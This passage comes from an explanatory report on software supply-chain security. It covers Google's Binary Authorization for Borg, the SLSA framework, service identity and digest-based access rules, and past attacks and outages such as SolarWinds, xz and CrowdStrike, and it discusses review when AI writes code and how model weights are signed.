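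The database caused another problem because the build system uploaded records in the background. If an upload failed unnoticed, the policy engine later rejected a properly built program, and the engineer did not know why. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance with the file it describes, so the policy engine does not have to look it up.

An early policy language let engineers express many kinds of rules, but it could not produce error messages that explained how to fix a problem after a rejection. Google therefore replaced it with a much more limited language.

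Google Cloud reports that success in introducing BAB across the company depended most on finding someone in each product group to lead the work. Google began with a few service owners who volunteered, and made the change mandatory later. One early benefit was that BAB automated many checks employees had made by hand in financial reporting, where US law requires tighter controls on data.

According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google first ran the policies in a "dry-run" mode that reported violations without blocking them. This avoided disrupting live services, but Google's operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually monitors only briefly, to confirm that the rules are right, and then starts blocking violations.

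### Services and code that get different treatment

In 2021, Google called BAB mandatory for all its production workloads, but the BAB paper describes a looser requirement. Every service on Borg must have a policy, but it does not have to be strict. If a service has no access to sensitive data, its owners might require only that its code be auditable, or turn BAB off entirely. Other services can get an approved exception in rare cases. Owners with a good enough reason can also opt out of blocking at deployment, though BAB still checks the service's jobs while they run.

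An ALTS certificate is therefore evidence of reviewed code only if the policy behind it requires review. Google says its rules require BAB protection for identities with access to user data or other sensitive information, which should cover the address-book service. Quality-assurance and development jobs without such access can run with fewer controls.

Machine learning code that developers keep rewriting is another exception, and Google Cloud groups high-frequency data analysis with it. A researcher developing a model might change and rerun the code many times in a day. If a colleague had to approve every version, the researcher would spend much of that day waiting.

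Google says it has "alternative controls" that compensate for the missing review, but it does not say what they are. One possible control is to require auditable code without requiring submission, since Google keeps the source of auditable code even if nobody submits it. Investigators could find out what a program had done, but the rule would not stop a harmful program from running. The exception covers the code that people write to develop models. Google's paper does not discuss how to review the weights that training produces.

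### SLSA, the public version

Google launched a public framework based on the same ideas in June 2021, after attackers compromised widely used software from SolarWinds and Codecov. The framework is called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"). It defines security levels that software producers can work towards and their customers can use to judge the result. The current SLSA specification lists BAB as its case study for a company that uses the framework internally.

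The specification has separate tracks for building software and for managing its source code. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero, and SLSA's *Source* track has four:

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but it may have no signature | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the provenance | The system preserves the history and records who made each change |
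| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from users' build steps | The system enforces the organisation's own rules for changes |
| 4 | No such level yet | Two trusted people agree to every change |

Google's process, as it describes it, closely resembles Build Level 3 together with Source Level 4.

The two tracks protect against different attacks. In the SolarWinds case, attackers broke into the build platform and added malicious code during each build, so reviewing the code in the repository would not have revealed it. A stronger build platform would have made that attack harder. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the repository added a change that redirected money to himself. Even a perfect build platform would not have stopped that change, but a second reviewer might have noticed it.

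SLSA originally had a single set of four levels that covered both subjects. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code, and version 1.2 restored them in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development.

Contributors to SLSA's source track wrote in April 2025 that the community had put off two-party review because it could not agree on whether to include it (SLSA, 2025). They call it the strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering, but a project with only one maintainer has nobody to do the second review. They made it the highest level so that small projects could still reach the three below. They also suggest that reviewers focus on security rather than details such as variable names.

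SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human, so an automated reviewer does not count as one of the two required reviewers. But an organisation can make a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates a project's libraries. The robot may then merge changes without two human reviewers, provided that no single person can influence its identity or code.

### Binary Authorization for Kubernetes

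Google also sells a version of the deployment check to its cloud customers. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers, much as Borg does inside Google, and Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) is Google's hosted version of it. According to Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, many customers still decided whether to run a program by checking who had asked to run it. An insider could therefore skip the normal tests and deploy other software, such as a cryptocurrency miner.

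The product, called Binary Authorization, works mainly with **attestations**, which Google defines here as signed records of a container image's location and digest. These differ from the hardware reports in remote attestation. A customer might require one attestation signed by its build system and another signed by its testing team before an image can run. If either is missing, Binary Authorization blocks the image and logs the reason.

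An attestation shows that someone approved an image, but it may not include the image's source. Google Cloud's *Use the SLSA check* describes a separate check that customers can use for this. The check confirms that Cloud Build, Google's build service for customers, built the image and that the source came from a repository on the customer's list, similar to the repository test in the MySQL example. Cloud Build produces provenance in a format from in-toto, a public framework for recording and checking the steps that produce software.

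This check is more limited than BAB. It accepts only images from Cloud Build, and Google offers it as a preview feature that logs violations without blocking them. Cloud Build produces no provenance for builds started by hand, so those images fail the check even if their source code is fine.

Other companies have built their own checks. Block, a financial technology company, added one to the system that admits programs to its Kubernetes clusters. The check verifies that each container image is signed with trusted keys and has attestations describing how the company built it.

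Google's customers can override Binary Authorization in an emergency, as Google's own engineers can with BAB. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that customers do this by adding a label to the job's configuration. GKE logs every use of the label, even if the image would have passed the check.

The two systems appear to respond differently when the check itself stops working. A BAB failure can block a deployment, which is one reason Google's engineers have an emergency flag. The GKE product can instead "fail open". If Binary Authorization is unavailable or takes too long to respond, GKE can run the image without a result and log the event, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. This keeps a customer's services available during an outage, but the customer has to read the logs to find out which programs started without a check.

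## How does the code behind a caller decide whether its request is allowed?

When Gmail requests someone's contacts, the address-book service checks which service is calling and which user the call is for. It does not inspect Gmail's code. Gmail's certificate indicates that the caller is running reviewed code, because Borg gives that certificate only to programs that meet Gmail's policy. Some cloud products use a more direct method, in which the data's owner writes the digest of an approved program into the access rule.

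### A request for someone's contacts

Suppose Carla is writing an email and Gmail needs her address book. Google describes the path of such a request in its BeyondProd paper:

1. Carla's browser sends the request to the Google Front End, the service that receives traffic from the internet.
2. The Google Front End forwards the request to Gmail over ALTS.
3. Gmail sends Carla's login credential, such as a cookie, to a central identity service. The identity service verifies it and returns an **end-user context ticket**, a short-lived signed credential that shows which user the request is for.
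4. Gmail calls the address-book service over ALTS and includes the ticket.
5. The address-book service checks both Gmail and the ticket. If every check passes, it returns Carla's contacts.

If the address-book service needs to call a database to find the contacts, it forwards Carla's ticket, and the database makes its own checks before it answers.

Google needs the ticket because a rule that simply lets Gmail call Google Contacts would let Gmail request any user's contacts at any time, as Google explains in its infrastructure overview. Google Contacts can instead check which user is named in the ticket and return only that user's data, so a bug in Gmail, or an engineer who misuses it, can do less damage.

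Google doesn't use tickets everywhere. Google Cloud services, for example, typically call each other through service agents, which are accounts that belong to services rather than people.

### The four checks

Google controls calls between services with a system named **service access management**. The address book's owners write a list of the services that may call it, and Google's infrastructure enforces the list automatically. The owners can also limit which functions a caller may use. For requests from engineers, the rules can require a justification or a second person's approval.

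The address-book service makes four checks on Gmail's request. Each one can stop a request that would pass the other three:

| Check | A request that only this check would stop |
|---|---|
| The caller has a valid certificate that Google has not revoked | A thief uses Gmail's stolen key and a fresh ticket for Carla, but Google has revoked the certificate |
| The caller may call this service and present tickets | A genuine photo-editing service uses Carla's ticket to request contacts it has no need for |
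| The ticket is valid | Gmail uses a ticket for Carla that expired yesterday |
| The user may see the requested data | A bug makes Gmail request David's contacts with Carla's ticket |

The engineer's copying program fails the certificate check because BAB blocks it before it gets a certificate. Even if she got it past BAB, she would need a valid ticket for every user to copy every address book.

An attacker who took over a running copy of Gmail would have a genuine certificate. He could probably read the contacts of people who were using that copy, since their tickets would pass through it. But those tickets would not let him read the contacts of someone who had not logged in for a year. *Security architecture*, a set of lecture notes for an MIT security course, treats the list of callers and the ticket as applications of least privilege, the principle that each program should get only the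 access it needs.

### What a certificate implies about the code

Of the four checks, only the certificate check provides evidence about the caller's code. According to Google, a valid certificate "implies" that the caller is running on a trusted machine and has passed BAB's checks. The address-book service receives the name of the calling service but, in Google's published descriptions, not the program's digest or provenance.

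Google does not spell out the reasoning behind "implies", but its papers together suggest five steps:

1. The caller has proved that it holds the private key for a Gmail certificate.
2. The certificate came from Borg Prime, which has the right to issue certificates for Gmail.
3. Borg Prime issued the certificate after BAB found that the program met Gmail's policy.
4. Gmail's policy requires reviewed code and configuration.
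5. Borg Prime sent the private key to a machine that had passed its start-up check, and nobody has copied the key since.

The ALTS handshake confirms that the caller holds the key and that Borg Prime was authorized to issue the certificate. The address-book service relies on other Google systems for everything else. For example, if an engineer used the emergency flag to start an unreviewed version of Gmail, that version would have the same identity as a reviewed one.

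Google wants to authenticate each service "based on the code and configuration that is deployed", not on which employee deployed it. The system does this indirectly. ALTS authenticates a service's name, and the policy for that name determines which code can use it. Different versions of Gmail have the same name, as do all the copies of each version. The certificate would also look the same if Gmail's owners loosened its policy.

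To guard against this, the owners of the data can restrict access to jobs that meet particular BAB requirements, according to Google Cloud. The address book's owners might, for instance, accept calls from Gmail only while Gmail's policy requires submitted code. Google Cloud also says that Google enforces policies both when a program starts and when it accesses data, but it does not explain how the service holding the data learns which requirements the caller has met. Google publishes data within the company about how well each system conforms to BAB, so the owners can look up a new caller before they add it to their list.

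### Writing a digest into the access rule

A hospital and a drug company might want to know how many of the hospital's patients took part in the company's drug trials, without showing each other their records. They could agree on a program that counts the matches and reveals only the total. Neither has reason to trust the other's build system or code reviewers, so a service name would be little help. Each would want to release its records only to the exact program they agreed on.

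Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a product for cases like this, runs the program in a container on a virtual machine (a software-based computer that shares a physical machine with others), inside a trusted execution environment. Google Cloud's attestation service issues a signed token that describes the machine and the container. The hospital's access system checks the token against a rule and releases the records, or the key that decrypts them, only if the token passes.

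A rule built from the examples in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* could look like this, with the digest shortened:

```
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:837ccb60..."
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
```

The first line requires the exact container image that the hospital and the company agreed on. If the company adds one line of code that prints patients' names, the image's digest changes and the hospital's system refuses the request.

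The second line requires the container to run on a supported production version of Confidential Space. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the use of Confidential Space with Amazon's cloud, found that a customer who left out this check could give access to a program running on a debug version, which is meant for development.

The third line requires that nobody has changed the command that starts the program. The same image can behave differently when started with other settings, so BAB also requires engineers to submit a job's configuration for review.

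Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar control through Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on its cloud servers. The hospital would encrypt its records and keep the key in AWS's key management service. A sample policy in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* lets an account called `data-processing` use a key only if the enclave's image has a particular digest. The enclave must send a signed attestation document with its request, and AWS denies the request if the document is missing or contains a different digest. The hospital can also require a particular digest for the enclave's kernel. AWS logs these values, so the hospital can later find out which program used the key.

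The AWS policy checks both the account's name and the program's digest, so an employee who can use the `data-processing` account still can't decrypt the records with her own program.

But the policy protects the records only if she can't change it. The security company Anjuna warns in *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* that some customers let administrators control access to a key through general account policies. Any such administrator could write a policy that bypasses the attestation condition. Google's BAB is stricter, since a colleague has to review every policy change an engineer makes.

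### Comparing the two methods

| | Named identity (BeyondProd) | Digest in the access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the data's owner must trust | Borg Prime, BAB, Google's build system and the owners of the caller's policy | The hardware maker, the attestation service and whoever approved the program |
| What the data's owner does when the caller releases a new version | Nothing | Adds the new digest to the rule |
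| How the owner withdraws access | Removes the caller's name from the list | Removes the digest from the rule |
| Whether it works between organizations | No, it relies on Google's internal systems | Yes, if both accept the attestation |

The practical difference is largest when a service releases a new version. Gmail's engineers can fix a bug and release the new version without telling the address-book team. If the address book accepted only particular digests, its owners would have to update the rule for every release of every service that calls it.

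Google's Confidential Space addresses this problem by letting customers use signatures instead of digests. The hospital and the drug company could appoint an auditor to inspect each version of the counting program and sign the ones that are safe. The hospital's rule would then contain a fingerprint of the auditor's public key and would not need to change for each release. This is closer to BeyondProd, because the hospital relies on the auditor's judgement of each version, much as the address-book service relies on BAB.

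Listing programs by digest makes it possible to withdraw access from a single version. If version 12 of the counting program has a flaw, the hospital can remove that version's digest and keep accepting version 13. The address book's owners can't do this with Gmail's name alone, because removing Gmail from their list would block every version. Google would have to stop the flawed copies or revoke their certificates instead.

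Digest rules work between organizations because an outsider can check the evidence. A Confidential Space token uses a common format for signed data, and Google Cloud explains how a company that does not use its access system can verify one by checking the signature, expiry time and intended recipient. With an ALTS certificate, an outsider could at most confirm that a program was Gmail. To know what that implied about the code, the outsider would need to see Gmail's policy and trust Google to enforce it.

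Remote attestation has its own weak points. Another NCC Group review of Confidential Space excluded from its scope side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes), attacks by someone with physical access to the processor, and attacks that involve the program's author. Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the drug company could hide a leak in the counting program. If the hospital approved the program without noticing the leak, the digest would match and the hospital would release its records.

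### A system that uses both

Google has combined the two methods in Private AI Compute, which runs AI models in its data centres on private data from people's phones. The security consultants Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe how its servers authenticate each other:

1. A server starts in a trusted execution environment and creates its own key pair.
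2. The processor produces a signed report that includes the digest of the server's software and its public key.
3. Borg Prime checks the report. If the server is running the right software on genuine hardware, Borg Prime signs a time-limited token for its public key.
4. Other servers check the token when they connect to it over ALTS.

Here, Borg Prime has hardware evidence of what the server loaded, so it doesn't have to infer this from what someone deployed. But the other servers still don't check that evidence themselves, and accept the token because they trust Borg Prime to have done so.

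Anderson and colleagues conclude that this arrangement gives users strong protection against a single malicious employee. Google as a whole could still get the data, for example by making Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered server. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data, and those chips have to work on it unencrypted.

The consultants work for NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on the project, including the public report. Although Google paid for the review, it gives some outside evidence about how Borg Prime works in Private AI Compute. It did not cover BAB or the platform that provides the trusted execution environments for most of the servers.

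### Programs as principals

The idea of giving access to a program, and not just to a person or machine, is much older than BeyondProd. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) developed a theory of who is responsible for a request. It uses **principal** to mean anything that can be the source of a request, including a person, a machine or a program.

Their central relation is "speaks for". If A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, anyone who receives a statement from A can treat it as a statement from B. For example, an encryption key can speak for its owner.

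Lampson and colleagues apply this to programs. If a machine N runs a program whose file has the digest D, they write the source of the program's requests as "N as D". People can't easily read digests, and each new version has a different one, so they also give the program a name, P. A trusted authority can sign a certificate stating that D ⇒ P.

This certificate can be used in two ways, depending on who checks it:

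- **The receiver checks it.** The machine sends a request from "N as D". The receiver finds the certificate for D ⇒ P and treats the request as coming from "N as P".
- **The machine checks it.** The machine confirms that D ⇒ P when it loads the program, then sends requests from "N as P". The receiver never needs to see D.

A Confidential Space rule works like the version in which the receiver checks, because the data's owner sees the digest. BeyondProd works like the version in which the machine checks, with Borg Prime and BAB checking for all of Google's machines. Lampson and colleagues explain why the receiver doesn't need the digest. If you trust machine A to run program P, they write, "you have to trust A not to lie to you" about running it. A dishonest machine could report the right digest as easily as the right name. Remote attestation weakens this argument, because the report comes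 from a chip that the machine's operator is not supposed to control.

The 1992 paper also describes how signatures can handle new releases. An organization can define a group called `trustedSW` and sign a certificate for each program that belongs to it. An access rule that names the group then accepts a new program as soon as the program has a certificate. A machine can also refuse to load any program outside the group, which is close to what Borg does with jobs that fail BAB's check.

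The theory covers users too. In one example, a request comes from `WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl`, which means that a workstation called WS is running the Taos operating system, which is running an accounting program for a user called bwl. The decision made by Google's back end also depends on the machine, the program and the user, but a single service identity represents the machine and the program, and a separate ticket identifies the user.

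In the 1992 design, the user's own key signs a statement that lets the workstation act for her, whereas at Google the central identity service issues the ticket after checking the user's login credential. An attacker who controlled that service could presumably issue tickets for anyone.

The same four researchers implemented the theory, and *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) reports that the implementation was efficient enough for a substantial community of users. Martín Abadi, one of the four, later helped to verify the ALTS handshake.

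### How old the evidence can be

A certificate shows the address-book service that Gmail passed a check in the past. Suppose Google deploys a version of Gmail on Monday and discovers a serious flaw in it on Tuesday. Gmail's owners fix the flaw and change the policy so that BAB rejects the old version.

Borg will no longer start new copies of Monday's version. For copies already running, BAB's daily check only alerts Gmail's owners, and Google Cloud does not say that the check withdraws their certificates. The old copies may therefore keep calling the address-book service until someone replaces them.

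Certificate renewal may not solve this problem either, because Google's papers describe the BAB check only for new jobs. An old copy of Gmail may therefore get another certificate. If Borg consulted BAB at each renewal, a program that no longer met its policy would soon lose its identity.

Google could revoke the old copies' certificates, but ALTS connections are long-lived, so one that is already open might outlast the revocation. In its 2017 paper, Google mentions no check of the revocation list after the handshake. If there is no such check, a copy of Gmail that connected on Monday could keep using that connection after Google revoked its certificate on Tuesday.

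Evidence about the user is more recent than evidence about the code. Carla's ticket is short-lived, and the address-book service checks access on each call. So if Carla loses permission to see a shared address book, the service can refuse her next request, even if its evidence about Gmail's code is a week old.

Confidential Space renews its evidence more often, fetching a new default token every hour, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*. If Google Cloud discovers a critical vulnerability in a version of Confidential Space, it can withdraw that version's STABLE label. A program that started under that version would then fail a rule requiring STABLE when it next renewed its token, without anyone having to stop the program. But the hospital couldn't take back records or keys it had already released.

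Frequent renewal can also cause failures. Each version of Confidential Space keeps the LATEST label for only about a month, so Google Cloud advises customers not to require it for long-running programs. Otherwise, the hospital's program could lose access halfway through its work because Google had released a newer version.

Lampson and colleagues faced the same trade-off in 1992. In their system, a conclusion expires as soon as any of the evidence for it expires, and a user's permission for a server to act on her behalf lasts about 30 minutes unless the server renews it. Renewal works only if the source of the evidence is available, and they found it hard to make one source both highly secure and highly available. They suggested having a very secure source issue long-lasting statements and a more available one confirm them at short intervals. An attacker who took over the more available source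 could delay a revocation but could not create new permissions.

Google could apply this idea to BAB by making each certificate depend on a recent confirmation that the program still meets its policy. Monday's version of Gmail would then lose access soon after the policy changed. But a long BAB outage would also cut off running services, whereas under the current design it mainly prevents new ones from starting.

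## What does verified provenance leave unproved?

When BAB lets a new version of the address-book service start, it has confirmed that Google's build system made the program from approved code. It is easy to read more into this than it shows. Suppose Ben's birthday feature contains a mistake, and the service crashes whenever someone saves a birthday on 29 February. People could make three separate claims about the new version:

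- **It is the version that Ben's colleague approved.** This is true, and the digest and signature are good evidence for it.
- **She was right to approve it.** This is false, because she missed the mistake. The provenance would look the same if she had approved the change without opening it.
- **It will handle the next request correctly.** This is true until someone enters a leap-day birthday, which could take an hour or several months.

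Provenance supports only the claim that this is the approved version. Several well-known attacks and outages show how much can still go wrong.

### A build that attackers controlled

In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders put malware on the systems that the software company SolarWinds used to build Orion, which helps large organisations monitor their networks. When a build started, the malware swapped one source file for a version with a back door, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and released it as a normal update, which up to about 18,000 customers installed.

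The signature did not reveal the tampering, because SolarWinds really had built and signed the update. A verifiable build makes this attack harder, unless the intruders take over the build service itself. Even then, if builds are repeatable, an independent rebuild could reveal the tampering, because the clean code would produce a file with a different digest.

Lees and Chuvakin recommend requiring several independent checks, so that no single failure is catastrophic. In their example, an image needs approval from a central build pipeline, a vulnerability scanner and a testing team, so an attacker who compromises the scanner still has to satisfy the other two. But the checks catch different problems. A scanner that looks for known flaws and testers who try out the product's features would probably both have approved the altered Orion, because the back door was new and the product still worked.

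### A maintainer who planted the flaw

The xz back door of 2024 came from a maintainer with authorized access to the project. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, and for years a single volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions containing the back door. On many Linux servers, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

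Provenance would have made part of this attack harder. Tan hid the malicious program among the test files in the public repository, but put a script needed to activate it only in the packages for download. A build made directly from the repository would have left out that script. But Tan could also change the repository, and could have put the script there at a greater risk of someone noticing, in which case every field in the provenance would still have been accurate.

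Imported code like this is a weak point in Google's process too. The only example Google Cloud gives of a check on imports is whether the version is the latest. That check would not have helped, because the latest version of xz in March 2024 contained the back door. Two engineers could have approved such an import without reading Tan's changes, and a program that used it could have met all of BAB's default rules.

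### Two people who agree

A malicious engineer inside a company has to write her change carefully enough that a coworker reviewing it will approve it. Spradlin and colleagues say this review makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. They say it offers no protection against insiders who collude, or against an outside attacker who takes over several insiders' accounts.

The copying engineer could persuade a friend on her team to approve her program. The program would then have accurate provenance and receive the address book's certificate. BAB would raise no alert, because the program would break none of its rules. She could act without the friend by using the emergency flag, but that would notify the security team.

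### How often reviewers miss security flaws

Most reviewers are honest, but they may still overlook a flaw. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

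*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz et al., 2021) describes an online experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed code that did not handle its input safely, a common flaw that is easy to fix. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 participants (41%) still did not.

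Google's reviewers may do better, since they know their own systems and have automated tests. But no reviewer in these experiments faced an author who had disguised the flaw, as Tan had. The effect of the warning also suggests that a reviewer's instructions matter. An approval is better evidence that code is safe if the reviewer was checking for security flaws than if they were checking whether birthdays display properly, but the code counts as "submitted code" either way.

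### Data that steers reviewed code

Many programs read rules from a file or database while they run. A new rule can make an unchanged program run instructions that nobody has tried before. Two large outages started this way, and neither was an attack.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends the program on each computer, called a sensor, frequent updates containing patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these updates, known as Rapid Response Content, as "configuration data; it is not code".

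In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could use a new type of pattern. A definitions file allowed each pattern to test 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testing did not reveal the mismatch because every test pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. The sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*.

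CrowdStrike had reasons to think the patterns were safe. Its preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, cites its tests of this type of pattern in March, its trust in an automated validator, and earlier patterns that had caused no trouble. But the validator also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. Microsoft's certification tests, which the sensor had also passed, used the content available at the time and could not cover patterns that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

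Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google's cloud services against quotas and other policies. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The code could not handle missing values, but this caused no trouble during the release because no policy yet triggered the new code.

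On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty part within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

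The companies' reports describe the following checks:

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the program | Functional tests, stress tests and Microsoft's certification | A region-by-region release |
| Checks on the new data | An automated validator that made a wrong assumption | None mentioned |
| Release of the new data | No staged rollout | Worldwide within seconds |
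| Review by a second person | Not mentioned in the report's six findings | Not mentioned for the code or the data |

In both outages, the computers were running the companies' own software, which contained a mistake that testing had missed. No record was false, and no program had been substituted. Signing the new data would not have helped, because the data was genuine too. CrowdStrike's sensor had worked for months with older patterns, and the new pattern would have been harmless on a sensor that supplied all 21 values. Someone had to run that sensor with the new pattern to discover the problem.

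BAB requires review of the settings an engineer supplies when a job starts, but the BAB paper describes no equivalent rule for the data a program reads afterwards. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that companies cannot treat all configuration as code, and they exclude changes after deployment from the scope of their chapter.

Both companies responded by changing how they release data. CrowdStrike began testing every new pattern and releasing it to progressively larger groups of computers, pausing at each stage to look for problems. Google said it would also spread policy data gradually, and it planned to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests could continue if one of its checks broke. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, but it would be dangerous for the check that keeps strangers out of Carla's address book.

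### When models write most of the code

The two-person rule dates from a time when people wrote the code they submitted. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2026, Google put the share at 75%.

Google requires someone other than the author to approve each code change, but this rule does not settle who the author is when an AI agent writes the code. The BAB paper, last revised in May 2024, does not mention such changes. If the engineer who instructs the model is the author, another engineer must still approve the change. If the model is the author, the engineer who instructed it could approve the change herself and meet the rule without involving anyone else.

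SLSA's highest source level avoids this problem because it requires two people, and a model cannot count as one of them. It makes an exception for trusted robots, but only if no single person can influence them. That condition would seem to exclude a coding agent, because an engineer who can tell a model what to write has much the same power over the result as someone who can edit a robot's code.

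Even if a second engineer must approve every change, she may have little time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

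The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed in several ways:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

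By the end, about a third of changes therefore had no human reviewer. Reviewers were commenting on more changes than before, but the total had grown so much that the number with no written human comment had roughly quadrupled. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, but no record shows whether she did.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects and would be especially poor at detecting a back door, since nobody undoes a change that appears to work. AI-authored changes were also no less likely than others to get a human review, once the researchers accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change. Human review appears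 to have become less common across the company, not just for code that models wrote.

These figures come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and an explicit target, so they may not apply to Google. But they show that a company can keep merging code at a growing rate after human reviewers stop looking at much of it. A policy requiring one human approval would have blocked the changes that had no human reviewer, but not the ones a human approved silently.

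An AI reviewer could read every change and might catch mistakes a tired engineer would miss. It could also stop the copying engineer if she couldn't change its instructions or override its decision. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, it may make the same mistake twice. An AI reviewer's approval also doesn't mean a second person has accepted responsibility. A company that counts it as the second approval has therefore let an automated test of the code replace a limit on what one employee can do.

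### Three reasons to trust a program

People can base trust in a program on more than approval. *Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL)* (Schneider, Walsh and Sirer, 2011) describes a system, designed for the experimental operating system Nexus, in which access can depend on where a program came from, what an automated analysis found, or whether trusted software encloses or has modified it. *Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) calls these the axiomatic, analytic and synthetic bases for trust.

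One of their examples is a program that wants to read a sensitive file. The file's owner needs to know that the program will not leak the contents to the disk or the network. The three bases would give her different kinds of assurance:

- **Axiomatic:** Someone she trusts vouches for the program. For instance, a company certifies that the program with a particular digest is trustworthy.
- **Analytic:** Someone or something examines what the program can do. In Nexus, an analyser can trace the channels between running programs and confirm that none of them leads from this program to the disk or network.
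- **Synthetic:** Trusted software prevents the program from misbehaving. For instance, the owner could run it in a sandbox that blocks the disk and the network.

Nexus records the evidence as statements in a formal logic. These are two of the statements for the axiomatic and analytic versions, with the process names simplified:

```
Company says isTrustworthy(Client)
Analyzer says not hasPath(Process12, Filesystem)
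```

In the first line, `Client` is the program's digest. Nexus links the running process to that digest in a further statement, using Lampson and colleagues' "speaks for" relation. The second line identifies the process directly and states that it has no route to the file system. When the program asks for the file, it supplies a proof that such statements satisfy the owner's rule, and Nexus checks the proof. The check took about a millisecond in Sirer and colleagues' tests, and far less when Nexus could reuse an earlier result.

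The logic does not guarantee that the statements it starts from are true. Hirsch and Clarkson (2012), in *Nexus Authorization Logic (NAL)*, proved that a revised version is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true statements to a false conclusion. But if the company vouches for a program with a back door, Nexus can still correctly derive that the program may read the file.

BAB relies mainly on the axiomatic basis. Sirer and colleagues classify lists of approved names, signatures from a vendor that has vetted the code, and rules based on digests as axiomatic. A reviewer analyses the code, but BAB receives only her approval. A policy can add analytic evidence by requiring a test or a vulnerability scan, although BAB then depends on whoever signs the result.

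Google uses synthetic methods elsewhere, such as in its build system, which confines engineers' scripts so that they cannot tamper with provenance. End-user context tickets similarly limit whose contacts Gmail can obtain, even if its reviewed code has a flaw. But a ticket restricts what other services will give Gmail and leaves the program itself unchanged, so it is not strictly a synthetic method.

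Sirer and colleagues argue that a digest taken when a program starts does not adequately describe a program whose behaviour depends on its inputs. The two outages exposed the same weakness. CrowdStrike's repairs used the other two bases for trust. Its build tools now check that the sensor's code supplies as many values as the definitions file requires, which is an analytic method. The sensor now checks the length of its list of values before reading from it, which is a synthetic method. With that check, a pattern that refers to a missing value can no longer make the sensor read past the end of the list, regardless of who approved the pattern. A bad pattern could still make the sensor block a harmless program, because the check limits only which memory the sensor reads.

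## Can model weights be identified and traced like a binary?

The refund assistant's decisions come from its model weights, so a payment service that wants to know what it is dealing with has to know which weights the assistant is using. If the shop keeps the weights on its own disk, it can identify them about as reliably as Google identifies a binary. It is much harder to check how someone trained the weights, or which weights the assistant is using when the shop rents a model from another company.

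### Signing a model made of many files

Developers usually split a large model's weights across several files and distribute them with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model works on. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over the whole collection.

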